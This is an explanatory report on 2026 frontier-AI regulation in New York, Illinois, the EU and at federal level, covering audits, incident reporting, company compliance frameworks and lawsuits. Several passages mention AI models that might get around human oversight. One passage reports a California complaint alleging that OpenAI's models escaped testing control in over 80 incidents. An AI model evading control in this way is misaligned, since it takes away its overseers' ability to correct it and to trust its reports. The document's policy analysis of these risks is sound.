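New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to change it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

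The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also left out the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

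New York is still stricter in some ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of how the company approaches them. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will review these reports and can write rules that require further disclosures. New York could therefore demand better evidence about dangerous capability tests without passing another law.

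Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work as intended.

The company chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

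The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the published scores match its records. But because this is a compliance audit, the auditor would not decide whether the alarm level on a virology test should be 22% or 31%.

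### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, a provider of such a model must test it (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

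Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following its code of practice, which covers the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

A signatory sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The signatory has to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can examine reasoning and evidence that the public never sees. California's Attorney General would have to demand similar material in an investigation to get it.

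The code also expects qualified, independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, companies may be able to use this second exception fairly often.

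The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

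### Separate documents for the law

Some companies responded to these laws by writing a second framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and uses it both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU code calls for. Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer has a threshold.

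OpenAI's legal document and its Preparedness Framework define severe harm very differently. The legal document uses SB 53's figures, which are at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for damage than the Framework's. The lower figures change less in practice than they seem to, because OpenAI kept nearly the same capability levels. A model that could help someone kill 60 people counts as a risk under the legal document, but OpenAI has no separate, more sensitive test to detect such a model.

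The legal document is also narrower in one respect. Under it, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, of internal models that might get around human oversight. The document describes how OpenAI protects unreleased weights, but it does not commit the company to assessing what an employee or thief could do with an unreleased model.

OpenAI has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which makes it less clear which of its promises the law enforces. California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI says that this is the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, it could argue that it had not broken SB 53. The Attorney General might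 answer that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful wherever a company makes them.

OpenAI worded some of the legal commitments so that they are almost impossible to break. For example, it says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. This is enough for California, which requires only a description of the company's approach, but the EU code calls for more. OpenAI also promises to review the document every year and, for the EU, to produce a plan to correct any failure to follow the code.

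### Federal testing and export controls

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department took much stronger action on 12 June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Lawfare analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice, because a company that knows the government can force a withdrawal has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

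Government testers could add knowledge that companies lack, such as classified information about nuclear weapons. They also don't depend on the model's sales. But the public learns little from tests that stay secret. In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which capabilities the government tests for, what result would lead it to intervene, or whether it treats every company alike.

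None of the three state laws lets a regulator withdraw a model because of its test results. The federal government has shown that it can do this, but it acted without public criteria that a company could follow or a critic could check.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

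The companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but a month before the standards are due. It is still unclear whether the auditors will examine dangerous capability tests or mainly check that a company has the right committees and procedures. It is also unclear how independent the auditors must be, whether the public will see their findings, and what happens if a company fails an audit.

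These details will largely determine whether the Accord helps with catastrophic misuse. OpenAI already counts its embedded assessors towards the Accord, although their work mainly concerns misalignment.

A later federal standard could partly replace the state laws, because they let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, accepts a federal substitute only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Accord's auditors might satisfy that condition, depending on the standards.

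### Testing safety claims in court

Public authorities can also use laws that aren't specific to AI to investigate whether a company's safety claims were true. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over the Hugging Face incident. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

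California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and withheld information from investigators. The state still has to prove these allegations, which concern control of the models, not misuse by customers.

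The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a violation of SB 53 could still be part of such a case. The penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 proven violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter more than the money.

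The investigation has already revealed that OpenAI's voluntary reporting of incidents was incomplete, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and companies may count incidents differently.

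Two other authorities could test companies' claims in a similar way. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could have trouble investigating tests on unreleased models.

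### Should outside verification be mandatory?

California's legislators argued that voluntary reporting was not enough because developers' reports were not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Some companies that promised a safety framework under the Seoul commitments never published one, which supports the legislators' argument. Illinois lawmakers also wanted to influence the whole country. They estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which could make it impractical for a company to follow the three states' rules only in those states.

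A legal duty also eases competitive pressure, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its general promise to pause. A company has less to lose by being careful if its competitors must meet the same requirements. But the state laws only partly achieve this, because each company can still choose how demanding its framework is.

Researchers have argued for combining company expertise with outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 lets companies choose their methods but requires them to produce evidence that can inform later laws. Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Some of the people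 involved have since joined organisations affected by the law, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the incident reports.

Opponents of detailed rules worry that laws will fall behind the technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The biology tests support this argument. If a law written in 2025 had required particular question sets, companies might still have to run tests that no longer distinguish between models.

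Companies have warned that outside assessors could leak hazardous information, and they have also tried to limit their legal obligations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that President Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's dangers need careful management.

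Finding enough auditors is also difficult. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If there are still too few good auditors by the deadline, companies may get reports that satisfy the law even though the auditors checked little.

These objections are stronger against laws that set particular tests or thresholds than against laws that require someone to verify the facts, because an auditor can check how a company ran its tests without deciding what score would be dangerous. Illinois lets companies impose security rules on auditors, which reduces the risk of leaks. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in the requirement, starting with the few companies whose models are closest to the most serious thresholds.
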